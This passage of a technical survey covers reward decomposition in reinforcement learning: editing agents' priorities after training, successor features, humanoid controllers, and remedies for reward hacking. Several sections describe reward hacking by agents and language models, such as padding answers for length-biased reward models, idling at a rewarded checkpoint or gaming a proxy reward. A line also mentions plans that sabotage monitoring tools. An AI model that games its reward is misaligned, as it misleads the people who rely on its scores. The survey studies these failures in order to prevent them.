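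They tested this on Gopher, an Atari game in which a farmer earns 0.8 for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling its holes. The learned channels focused on relevant objects such as the farmer and the gopher. Without the extra constraints, the channels focused on irrelevant objects such as a passing bird, or on nothing in particular. Even with the constraints, the researchers had to inspect the finished channels to find which one represented the gopher reward. The method predicted rewards less accurately in Ms. Pac-Man, where the rewards depend on each other because Pac-Man can eat ghosts only after eating a power pill.

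### From expected rewards to their causes

A bar for expected food does not show what in the agent's surroundings made it expect food. The bar would be the same whether the agent had recognised the fruit or was relying on a patch of background that happened to be near fruit during training.

Anderson and colleagues also computed a saliency map for each reward component, but a highlighted region is easy to misread. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps on game-playing agents and found that the explanations were often impossible to falsify. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing these by changing the game. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, a map highlighted a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim for tunnels. When they tested this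 by mirroring the nearby bricks, the highlighting around the tunnel disappeared.

Lu and colleagues found a similar problem in a decomposed agent. When the farmer in Gopher had just filled a hole, the saliency map for the hole-filling head highlighted the scoreboard. The score changes because of the reward, so it cannot be the reward's cause. A head trained to predict only the immediate reward gave a more sensible, though still imprecise, map. Lu and colleagues suggest that a long-term value combines many future events into one number, which obscures the link between cause and effect.

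The paper's own method replaces the map with a learned mask for each component, which hides everything except the part of the state needed to predict that reward. The masks can be tested by giving the agent only the masked state and checking whether it still chooses the same action. It did so 85% of the time in Gopher but only 66% of the time in Ms. Pac-Man. When the masks were not trained to be small and distinct, the figure for Ms. Pac-Man rose to 88%. In that game, the masks that were easiest to interpret therefore left out information the agent was using in about a third of its decisions.

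### When the policy is a separate network

A Q-learning agent chooses actions directly from the values its heads output. Changing those values enough changes the action, so they accurately explain the agent's choice. An actor-critic agent's values don't explain its choices in the same way, because its policy can run without the critic that trained it.

How closely the policy agrees with the value heads depends on the algorithm. SAC-D trains its policy to choose actions to which its heads assign high values. MacGlashan and colleagues note that the link is weaker in methods that train the policy on the returns the agent actually received. Many of these methods, including standard PPO, also learn values only for states, not for actions. Without action values to subtract, neither a reward difference explanation nor the influence metric can be computed. A multi-head critic of this kind can show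 that expected correctness fell after a language model wrote a certain sentence, but not how other sentences would have compared.

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, October 2026) shows how much can be learned from a critic with a single output for the total reward, and what remains hidden. The paper studies one PPO agent trained to play Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The game has 22 achievements, such as making a pickaxe or finding a diamond, and each gives a reward of 1 the first time only. The agent also receives 0.1 for each point of health it gains and −0.1 for each point it loses.

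The critic's predictions started high and fell to nearly zero as each game went on. That is reasonable, since fewer rewards remain, but the agent had no memory and the critic had no direct record of past achievements. The researchers suspected that the critic was inferring them from the inventory, the list of tools and materials the agent carries. They took an early and a late moment from each of 10,000 games and swapped the inventories, leaving everything else the same. In 89% of the pairs, the late inventory lowered the predicted value at both moments, even though it gave the agent better tools.

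The critic had also learned some of the game's rules. An agent needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond, and in 96% of the states tested, the critic gave its highest value to the combination of a visible diamond and an iron pickaxe, and lower values when either was missing.

Naderi and colleagues suggest replacing the single value with a structured vector. Separate heads for the achievements would have made the decline easier to understand. When the agent acquires a stone pickaxe, for example, the head for making one should drop to zero while the head for collecting iron rises. But the heads alone would not have revealed that the critic was using the inventory to measure progress, because the inventory is an input, not a reward. Discovering that required changing the input and observing how the output changed.

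The agent's score also did not explain why it ended 69% of its games by walking into lava, which kills it without the penalties that come with a gradual loss of health. Just before this, food, water or energy was almost always close to running out, and in 72% of cases the critic predicted a negative total for the rest of the game. In the other 28%, it did not, so its value estimate does not explain why the agent ended the game. With a separate health head, a designer could have checked whether expected health losses accounted for the negative predictions. When the researchers trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, the behaviour stopped.

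## Changing an agent's priorities after training

Suppose the designers of the agent at the fork decide they underrated shocks and triple their weight. The risky option now earns 10 − 9 = 1 instead of 7. Going left and then taking the safe option becomes the best plan, worth 5.4. An agent that learned only from the summed reward still estimates 7 for the risky option, 6 for the safe one and 6.3 for going left. It cannot recalculate the 7 because it has no record of how much of it came from food and how much from shocks.

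The agent has to learn about the change from further shocks. With a step size of 0.1, its next visit to the risky option lowers that estimate from 7 to 6.4, which is still above 6. The following visit lowers it to 5.86, and the agent switches to the safe option.

The delay causes only two extra shocks here, but it grows with the length of the task. Suppose an agent walks a corridor of 50 steps with a reward at the end, and corrects each estimate using only the next one. On its first run after the change, it corrects the estimate for the last step. On its second run, it corrects the one before that, and it doesn't correct the estimate at the entrance until the 50th run. Methods that pass errors back over several steps at a time shorten this delay but don't remove it.

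### Byrnes's proposal

Steven Byrnes wrote his 2021 proposal with this delay in mind. He illustrated it with a person who suddenly stops enjoying the respect of others. The person would keep telling jokes until a few of them had brought no pleasure, and an interest in football that developed because it helped them fit in might take months to fade. Byrnes argued that designers who change the reward of a very capable AI system for safety reasons would need its behavior to change right away. He also expected retraining from scratch to take too long.

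His other motive was interpretability. If a system gives a plan a single high value, its developers can't tell from that number whether the plan carries out yesterday's instruction or sabotages their monitoring tools.

In Byrnes's design, the reward is a vector, and the value function predicts each component separately. The agent adds up the predictions to compare two options. Policy learning is unchanged and uses the summed prediction error as its training signal. The agent therefore behaves like an ordinary one until somebody changes the weights in the sum, which immediately changes its values.

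Byrnes also considered giving each component its own policy, but expected the system to then need several times the resources. He estimated that the extra value outputs would add only a few per cent, since having 20 outputs instead of one adds little to a large network. His estimate doesn't include the two fixes that MacGlashan and colleagues needed before their decomposed agent matched an ordinary one. The naive version, which is closest to what Byrnes described, learned worse policies. Interference between the value outputs could be a problem in a large model too.

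Later in 2021, Byrnes wrote that he had come to think the human brain does roughly what he had proposed, which made him more confident that the design was practical. This argument depends on his account of the brain, which is a hypothesis.

### What the edit does at the fork

An agent with separate values has (9, −2.7) for left and (4.5, 0) for right. With the weight on shock at 3, left is worth 9 − 8.1 = 0.9 and right is worth 4.5, so the agent turns right immediately, without another shock. Its old behaviour would have earned 0.9. By the policy improvement theorem, an agent that has accurate values for its old policy and always picks the action with the highest value does at least as well as the old policy did.

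The edited agent still misses the best plan, which is worth 5.4. The value of 0.9 at the fork assumes that the agent will take the risky option at the junction. The agent would now take the safe option there, because its heads would give 6 for the safe option and 1 for the risky one, but the values at the fork do not yet reflect this.

More experience on the left-hand path would correct them, but the agent now avoids that path. Suppose it acts at random on one step in ten, and so goes left on 5% of its runs. With a step size of 0.1, the total for left passes 4.5 only after 16 visits, which would take about 320 runs. The agent with the summed reward kept going left and found the best plan after two shocks. Here the edit prevents harm immediately but makes the best plan harder to find, which is worthwhile if a shock is a serious accident but not if it is minor.

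One reader of the proposal objected that the delay affects only agents without a model of their environment. An agent that can predict where its actions lead can recalculate the value of each plan as soon as the reward changes. Psychologists use this difference to tell which kind of learning a mouse relies on. When they change the reward at the end of a maze, a mouse learning without a model has to reach it several times before choosing a new route, while a mouse using a model changes its route straight away.

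Byrnes replied that "model-based" and "model-free" each cover many algorithms. Some agents combine the two, looking a few steps ahead and relying on stored values beyond that. Old summed values would still mislead such an agent, so separate values are useful to it too. At the fork, it only needs to predict that left leads to the junction. It can then reweight the values stored there, calculate left's value as 0.9 × max(1, 6) = 5.4, and find the best plan immediately.

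### Successor features and a library of policies

Other readers pointed out that a method called successor features already did much of what Byrnes wanted. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, consider agents whose task changes while the environment stays the same. For example, a factory might make the same goods every month and sell them at different prices. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features $\phi$, and the agent learns the expected discounted total of each feature:

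$$r = \phi \cdot w, \qquad \psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_t \,\Big|\, s, a\Big], \qquad Q^\pi_w(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w$$

The totals $\psi^\pi$ are the successor features. Once the agent has them, it can calculate the value of its policy for any weights $w$ with a single dot product, because the value of a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of their values.

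A feature can be anything that happens in the environment, such as picking up an object of a certain type. It can also be a reward. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) shows that the rewards of enough different tasks can replace the original features without loss. The successor features are then ordinary action values, one for each reward. The food and shock heads at the fork are therefore already successor features, and reweighting them has the same limitation because they describe only one policy.

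Barreto and colleagues' remedy is to store successor features for several policies, $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$. When the weights change, the agent calculates the new value of every action under every stored policy and picks the action with the highest value anywhere in the list:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \max_i\; \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot w$$

Generalised policy improvement extends the classic policy improvement theorem from one policy to many. If every stored value estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true value, the value of the policy it produces is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ below the best stored policy's, for any state and action.

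If its value estimates are accurate, the agent does at least as well as the best policy in its library. It can also do better than all of them, because it can use different policies' values in different states.

One extra policy is enough at the fork. Suppose the agent has also stored the values for the policy of going left and taking the safe option, which it would learn with any weight on shock above 1.33.

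| | Left (food, shock) | Right (food, shock) | Left, shock weight 3 | Right, shock weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored policy 1: left, then risky | 9, −2.7 | 4.5, 0 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Stored policy 2: left, then safe | 5.4, 0 | 4.5, 0 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Higher of the two | | | 5.4 | 4.5 |

The agent now goes left, takes the safe option and gets 5.4, with no further learning. These two policies are enough for any non-negative weights, because turning right never beats going left and then taking the safe option. A realistic task could need far more policies.

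A second theorem covers the case where the library does not contain the ideal policy. If the agent has learned the best policy for each of several weightings $w_j$, its loss on a new weighting $w$, compared with the best possible policy, is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert + \epsilon\Big)$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size that the feature vector can have. The loss is therefore small when the new priorities are close to some that the agent has already trained on. As a forecast, the bound is very loose. For an agent at the fork that has trained only with equal weights, tripling the weight on shock gives a bound of about 418, in a task where no choice is now worth more than 6. The theorem is more useful as advice on what to store. The designer can spread the training weights across the range that might matter later, and skip a new policy if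 its weights are close to an existing one's.

Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with four rooms containing three classes of object. Every 20,000 steps, the reward for each class changed to a random number between −1 and 1, for a total of 250 tasks. At each change, the agent stored its successor features and began a new set. Its average return was more than double that of an earlier method that also reuses old policies. The earlier method's return was about twice that of ordinary Q-learning. In a second test, a simulated robot arm trained to reach four targets also got better at reaching eight others it had not trained on.

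Both tests kept the environment fixed. Lehnert and colleagues point out in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that successor features depend on the environment's dynamics as well as the policy. If someone moved the shock from the risky option to the safe one, the values of going left would be wrong for both stored policies, and no choice of weights would correct both.

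### A policy that takes the reward as an input

A library needs a separate set of values for each policy. Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, replace the library with a single policy network that takes a description of the task as an extra input.

The method starts from discounted visit counts, which, as before, give a fixed policy's value when multiplied by the rewards and added up. A robot has far too many possible states for a table of these counts, so the method approximates each one with the product of two learned vectors:

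$$M^{\pi_z}(s' \mid s,a) \;\approx\; F(s,a,z) \cdot B(s')\; \rho(s')$$

Here $M$ is the expected number of visits to $s'$, and $\rho(s')$ is how common that state is in the training data. The forward vector $F$ describes where the agent is heading from its current state, and the backward vector $B$ describes the state it might reach. The vector $z$ specifies the task, and $\pi_z$ is the policy for that task. Multiplying the counts by the reward $r$ and adding them up gives

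$$Q(s,a) \;\approx\; F(s,a,z) \cdot z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \rho}\big[B(s')\, r(s')\big]$$

Everything the agent needs from the reward is now in one vector, $z_r$. During training there is no task reward. The algorithm draws many different vectors $z$ and trains the policy to maximise $F(s,a,z) \cdot z$ for each. To give the finished agent a new goal, a designer follows three steps:

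1. Take a sample of states from the training data and calculate the new reward for each.
2. Multiply each state's backward vector by its reward, and average the results to get $z_r$.
3. Feed $z_r$ to the policy.

Because this average is linear in the reward, the vector for a weighted sum of reward components is the same weighted sum of the components' vectors. A designer can therefore calculate one vector for food and one for shock and mix them as needed. Unlike ordinary heads, which can also be reweighted, $F$ depends on $z$, so it evaluates the policy for the new task. A well-trained agent at the fork would go left and take the safe option as soon as it received the new vector.

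### Humanoid robots that follow new rewards

In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) used this method to train Meta Motivo, a controller for a simulated human body with 69 action dimensions. Policies for random task vectors would mostly make the body flail, so the training also rewarded movements that resembled those in a 29-hour library of human motion capture.

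They then tested the controller on 45 rewards for things like moving at a given speed or raising an arm, and compared it with TD3, a conventional algorithm that trained a new agent from scratch for each reward. This comparison is close to the standard for editability set out at the beginning.

| Method | Average return | Work needed for a new reward |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 249.7 | Training a new agent |
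| Planner that uses the simulator itself | 178.5 | At least 30 minutes per episode |
| Meta Motivo, 25 million parameters | 151.7 | About 10 seconds |
| Meta Motivo, 288 million parameters | 179.9 | Not reported |

The smaller Meta Motivo model achieved 61% of TD3's performance and the larger one 72%. The gap may be less important than it looks, because fifty people who watched clips of TD3 and the smaller model judged that the two solved the reward tasks about equally often. They found Meta Motivo's movements more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3's in 4%. The rewards did not depend on how natural the movement was, so TD3 was not trained to move naturally. Meta Motivo did worst on tasks unlike its motion data, such as moving along the ground.

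*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a physical robot, the Unitree G1. Using one trained policy, the robot could sit, crouch, walk at a requested speed or raise its arms, depending on the reward. Rewards could also be combined without retraining. For example, adding the reward for raised arms to the one for walking backwards made the robot do both.

Commands derived from rewards were the weakest part of the system. In simulation, the deployable version scored 26% lower on reward tasks than an idealised version with perfect sensing and no random variation in the physics, but only 2% lower at copying a recorded motion. The behaviour also depended on which states happened to be in the sample used to calculate $z_r$. When the researchers repeated the calculation for two of the rewards, one gave fairly consistent behaviour, but a few of the policies for the other performed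 very poorly. A designer who edits a robot this way should test the new behaviour before relying on it.

*P-BFM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets the same command produce different movements on different terrain. It adds a depth camera to the policy's inputs but keeps terrain out of the backward vectors. A reward for walking forward on flat ground therefore gives the same $z_r$ everywhere, and the policy adapts the movement to stairs or slopes. The paper demonstrates this in simulation and on a real G1, but gives scores only for motion tracking, so it is unclear how much reward the robot would earn compared with one trained for the specific task. The task vector also preserved a movement's style better than its direction, so the researchers had to add explicit inputs for heading and speed. Without these, the robot drifted off course or stepped on the spot in front of obstacles.

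### Weights as an input, and mixtures of language models

When the designer already knows the reward components, a simpler way to train one policy for many priorities is to give it the components' weights as input. Friedman and Fontaine (2018), in *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave these weights to both the policy and the value network. They stored each experience several times with different random weights, recalculating the total reward for each copy, so the agent could learn about several sets of priorities from one action. Recalculating the reward requires the environment to report the components separately, but the value network needs only one output.

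The test was a particle that had to reach a point on a line, with one penalty for time and another for fuel. Increasing the weight on the time penalty after training made the particle arrive sooner and use more fuel, as it should. The behaviour was close to optimal. With moderate weights, the best plan is to accelerate hard, coast and then brake hard, but the agent saved fuel by accelerating more gently.

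A language model can learn from weights in the same way if its developers include them in the prompt during training. Another approach is to train a separate copy of the model on each reward and combine the copies afterwards. To see why this can work, consider the usual training objective, which rewards high scores and penalises moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best model for reward $i$ gives a response $y$ the probability

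$$\pi_i(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r_i(y)/\beta}$$

Raise each model's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiply them together. If the weights add up to 1, the result is

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{\sum_i w_i r_i(y)/\beta}$$

which is exactly the best model for the weighted sum of the rewards. A developer can then change the weights without further training.

Suppose a model can give three responses with equal probability: a detailed one that scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a refusal that scores 0 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, and a careful answer that scores 1.5 on both. With $\beta = 1$, the copy trained on helpfulness gives the detailed response 57% of the time, and the copy trained on safety refuses 57% of the time. Each gives the careful answer 35% of the time. Combining the copies with equal weights raises that to 45% and makes the careful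 answer the most likely response.

The equation applies to whole responses, and a language model writes one token at a time. Combining the copies' probabilities token by token is only an approximation, and it requires running every copy. A cheaper method, sometimes called rewarded soups, averages the copies' parameters to make one model:

$$\theta = \sum_i w_i\, \theta_i$$

This comes close to the multiplication above if the models' log-probabilities change roughly in proportion to their parameters, which is more plausible when all the copies started from the same model and stayed close to it. The approximation isn't guaranteed to hold in general, so developers need to test an averaged model at the weights they intend to use.

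### Components that nobody recorded

All these methods adjust only quantities the designers anticipated. If the designers of the agent at the fork later decide they care about noise, they cannot raise its weight, because no head has learned to predict it.

Barreto and colleagues proved a version of their guarantee that covers such cases. The loss for an arbitrary reward $r$ is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\lVert r - r_i \rVert_\infty + \min_j \lVert r_i - r_j \rVert_\infty + \epsilon\Big)$$

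where $r_i$ is any reward that the features can express, the rewards $r_j$ are the ones with stored policies, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_\infty$ is the largest difference over all states and actions. The second term shrinks as the library grows. The first does not, because it measures the part of the new goal that the features leave out.

Forward-backward agents learn their own features, which widens the range of possible edits but makes the limits of that range harder to see. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) note in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* that these agents can produce near-optimal policies only for rewards that are weighted sums of the learned features. Features can also become too similar, and if two of them always rise and fall together, no choice of weights can reward one and penalise the other. When a network was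 trained only to predict its own next features, the features of different states grew increasingly alike. Adding a penalty that kept them distinct improved the average return on later tasks. On the 45 humanoid rewards, the resulting agent was competitive with earlier methods, but all the methods compared did poorly on some tasks, such as crawling.

A robot may be capable of a behaviour that its reward input cannot specify. The backward vectors in BFM-Zero describe only the robot's body, so a reward for opening a door has no corresponding $z_r$. Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Jacobian Steer*, left the trained policy unchanged and searched in simulation for sequences of task vectors that would make it handle objects. Their method works out which small changes to the task vector would move the joints in a useful direction. With this method, the robot lifted a shutter and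 got through the opening in seven of ten attempts, while a direct search over task vectors never succeeded. With retries, the method succeeded every time. The policy could therefore already coordinate the movements, but finding the right task vectors required minutes of simulation for each task and full information about the objects.

### Habits and other traces of the old reward

Editing an agent's values changes its behaviour immediately only if the agent uses them to choose actions. In an actor-critic agent the policy is a separate network, so reweighting the critic doesn't change behaviour until training resumes. Even then, the policy changes slowly if it already strongly favours one action. Suppose the agent goes left at the fork 99% of the time, and the designers then triple the weight on shock. In the basic policy update, the expected push away from left is proportional to $p(1-p)$,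 where $p$ is the probability of going left. The push is about 25 times weaker at 99% than at 50%, because the agent so rarely tries the alternative.

Byrnes accepted that his design leaves habits in place. The person who no longer cares about respect would still think of jokes, and might occasionally tell one without thinking. But he expected the joke to seem unappealing as soon as the person considered it. He thought this was probably enough for safety, because he worried most about new, clever plans, and an agent would almost certainly evaluate those before acting on them.

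This argument depends on the agent generating options and then checking their values. A language model trained with PPO does not do this by default, since it writes its responses without using the critic. Developers could add the check by having the model propose several responses and using reweighted value heads to choose among them, but the choice would still be limited to what the policy proposes. If the policy goes left at the fork 99% of the time, there is only about a 10% chance that any of ten proposals goes right.

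Some drives are also out of reach because the designers built them into the policy during training. BFM-Zero's policy maximises

$$F(s,a,z) \cdot z + \lambda_D\, Q_D(s,a,z) + \lambda_R\, Q_R(s,a,z)$$

where $Q_D$ is the value of moving like a human and $Q_R$ is the value of avoiding things like extreme joint angles. A new reward changes $z$, but the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_R$ are fixed once training ends. This is useful if the designers want a safety limit that users cannot switch off. It is a drawback if they later find that the limit was wrong, because they would have to train the policy again.

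Setting a component's weight to zero does not undo its earlier effects on the network. A head trained to predict shocks has shaped the layers it shares with the other heads, and those layers stay as they are. The head also continues to predict shocks, which could be useful if the designers want to monitor them. An agent that avoided shocks throughout training has little data about the places where they occur, so its estimates of the food there may be poor when it starts visiting those places after the change.

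Friedman and Fontaine's particle agent had a small failure of this kind, even though it was trained on the whole range of weights. With no weight on time, the best policy is to stay still and use no fuel. The trained agent kept up a slight, constant acceleration, which used fuel and never got it to the goal.

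## Reward hacking when a component is wrong or missing

The cleaning robot rewarded only for the attic has no component for the other rooms. If the attic channel counted the robot's trips up the ladder instead of how clean the attic was, the component would be present but wrong. Separate channels help much more with wrong components than with missing ones. (An agent can also hack a reward whose components are all sound, if the rule for combining them is not.)

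*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes any reward as a compressed version of what people want. Compression gives different behaviours the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument might earn equal reward. A vector of components compresses less than a single number, but it still can't distinguish behaviours that differ only in something no component measures.

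### Goals that no component measures

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses how much harm can result from omitting attributes from a reward. In its model, a person's utility rises with each of $L$ attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so an agent can eventually gain more of one attribute only by giving up some of another. The agent maximises a reward that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes.

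If the agent settles on a final state, every unmeasured attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the agent could lower that attribute further, use the freed resources to raise a measured one, and earn more reward.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with high diversity and well-being, raises both rewarded attributes at the same rate, and takes equally from the other two, which cannot fall below zero:

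| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises with the reward at first, so a designer who checked the system early would find the reward a good guide. The final loss is modest in this example only because the attributes cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an unmeasured attribute can fall far enough, utility eventually drops below any given level. Their result requires that moving the state of the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns to each attribute, with some technical conditions, are enough to guarantee this.

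The theorem covers every continuous reward that increases with each measured attribute, including a weighted sum with any positive weights and a sum of square roots, so neither splitting the reward nor reweighting its parts avoids the problem. It does not cover agents that stop at a set point, such as the homeostatic agents. A system that aimed to hold revenue and engagement at 5 would have no reason to reduce the other two attributes further or to protect them.

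The model also assumes that the reward stays fixed and that optimisation continues without limit. Neither is usually true, and the theorem doesn't predict how soon the decline begins.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to stop the agent from changing the unmeasured attributes, which is hard when nobody has a list of them. The other is for the person to update the reward at regular intervals, each time picking the attributes for which a little more resource would currently add the most utility. In the example, these are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, when the person should stop. Small steps of this kind are guaranteed to raise utility if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. Separate value heads suit the second remedy, but only for attributes that already have a head.

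People's judgements can also supply a missing term. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's reward and learn a correction $g$ to add to it:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

1. An agent trains on the current reward.
2. A person compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as an older system, and states which is better.
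3. The algorithm fits $g$ so that the corrected reward agrees with these preferences, and the cycle repeats.

Two penalties keep the correction $g$ small. One holds $g$ near zero where the original reward ranked the behaviours correctly. The other applies where the ranking was wrong, and holds $g$ near zero on the behaviour the person preferred, so the correction mostly lowers the reward for the behaviour they rejected. On reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or beat all the alternatives and needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. The correction works like an extra reward component, but it is harder to interpret than a channel labelled "kitchen". The method also depends on the person noticing the damage when comparing behaviours.

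### Discarding a contaminated component

A component can be wrong because it rewards a means as though it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward of this kind can cause severe failure. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 100 for reaching a goal but then needs 10,000 steps to reach it again, an average of 0.01 per step. If a second component gives 0.05 per step for standing at the last checkpoint, the agent gets five times as much reward by waiting there forever. A designer who saw each component's return separately would notice that all the reward came from the checkpoint component, and could remove that component.

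Removal is harder when one learned score mixes a good signal with a bad one. Language model developers often use a reward model trained on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. The usual Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that a person prefers response $y^+$ to response $y^-$ at

$$\sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

People tend to prefer longer responses, so the reward model learns to score them higher, and a language model trained on those scores learns to pad its responses.

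*ODIN* (2024) separates the two signals before training the language model. Its reward model has a quality head $r^Q$ and a length head $r^L$ on a shared network, and the sum of the two has to predict people's preferences. An extra loss pushes the heads apart:

$$\big|\text{corr}(r^Q, \text{length})\big| - \text{corr}(r^L, \text{length})$$

This penalty is lowest when the length head tracks length perfectly and the quality head is uncorrelated with it. A second penalty keeps the two heads' weight vectors at right angles. After training, the researchers discarded the length head and used only the quality head as the reward.

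| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN's quality head |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with length (Kendall's τ) | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Agreement with people, all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Agreement when people preferred the longer response | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Agreement when people preferred the shorter response | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The near-zero correlation overstates the reduction in length bias. Based on the last two rows, the ordinary model picked the longer response in about 78% of the test pairs and ODIN's quality head in about 73%, while people preferred it in 66%. ODIN measures correlation across batches that mix many prompts, so a preference for the longer of two answers to the same prompt can remain even when that correlation is near zero.

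The language models still improved. The researchers trained Vicuna-7B with ODIN's reward model and with an ordinary one, then had GPT-4 compare responses of similar length. The models trained with ODIN scored higher except on the shortest responses, even though the ordinary reward model was helped by extra tuning, length penalties and caps on the reward. Eight students who compared responses of similar length also preferred ODIN's, by a margin that grew with length.

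Later work found that removing one known bias does not always prevent reward hacking. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025; ICLR 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues used PPO to train a small language model with ODIN as the reward, on prompts from a different source than ODIN's training data. During training, the model's "gold" score, given by a larger reward model that was not used in the training, fell. ODIN requires someone to identify the bias in advance and measure it, and length is unusually easy to measure.

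### Training attribute scores alongside a preference score

Zhang and colleagues' alternative does not require anyone to name the bias. Their reward model has one head for overall preference and another that predicts ratings of several attributes, such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. Both heads use the same features $f$ from a shared network, and the loss is the sum of the two ordinary losses:

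$$-\log \sigma\big(w_S \cdot [f(y^+) - f(y^-)]\big) + \lVert W_M^\top f(y) - \text{ratings} \rVert^2$$

A preference label records only which response was better. Training on the ratings helps the network learn features that represent how the responses differ, which the preference head can also use. The ratings act much like UNREAL's auxiliary tasks.

The researchers also prove that a high preference score guarantees a minimum average attribute score:

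$$r_{\text{attributes}} \ge c\, r_{\text{preference}} - \varepsilon$$

Any two bounded scores satisfy this for some $\varepsilon$, so the guarantee is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is small. The experiments are better evidence. In the test where ODIN's gold score fell, the gold score of the model trained on the joint preference head kept rising. Averaging in the attribute scores made little difference, which suggests that most of the benefit came through the shared features.

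Training the two heads in separate networks and combining their scores worked less well. The combination was worse at picking the best of many responses than a preference model alone, because the attribute model had too little data to be accurate. Joint training improved both heads on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better response. The preference head of a 2-billion-parameter model rose from 64.2 to 71.0, and the attribute head of a 7-billion-parameter model from 66.0 to 79.9.

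The joint model received attribute ratings that the ordinary preference model lacked, so these gains don't show that separate channels resist hacking better than a sum of the same signals. When the researchers built the reward models on Mistral-7B, a stronger network, the ordinary one showed no clear hacking on the unfamiliar prompts, though the joint model still did better.

### Limiting what each component can contribute

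A designer who doesn't know which component is wrong can limit how much any of them adds to the total. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, transform each reward before summing:

$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a response that is already good enough on property $i$. Far below the reference, the transformed reward rises by almost as much as the original. Above it, the curve flattens, and a response at the reference can gain at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ from further improvement. If a flaw in the helpfulness model adds 20 points to such a response, those points could offset a 20-point fall in harmlessness in a plain sum. After the transformation, the flaw adds less than 0.69. A flaw that makes a bad response look acceptable can still add a lot, because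 the curve is steep below the reference.

The transformation can also be interpreted in terms of probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$ is the chance that a person prefers the response to the reference on property $i$. If the judgements on different properties are independent, the sum of the transformed rewards is the log-probability that the response beats the reference on all of them. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The original rewards have the same sum for both responses. The probability of beating the reference on both properties is 0.81 for the first response and about 0.45 for the second, so the transformed sum is higher for the first, more balanced response.

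Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful and harmless. At every distance from the starting model, the transformed rewards produced more responses that beat the starting model's median on both properties than the best weighted sum of the untransformed rewards did. When they trained on one property at a time, the transformation also reduced two shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional such as a doctor or lawyer. Each prompt needs its own reference, because preference data determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Without per-prompt references, the transformation made the results worse.

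The evaluator in the two-property test was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the smaller models that supplied the rewards. It could detect errors caused by the smaller models' limited size, but it would probably share any bias in the data.

### Components that share a flaw

Shared bias is the main reason that adding more scores gives less protection than it seems to. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true reward plus a bias and random noise. For several judges, it helps to split the bias into a shared part $b$ and a part $e_i$ specific to each judge, which here includes the noise:

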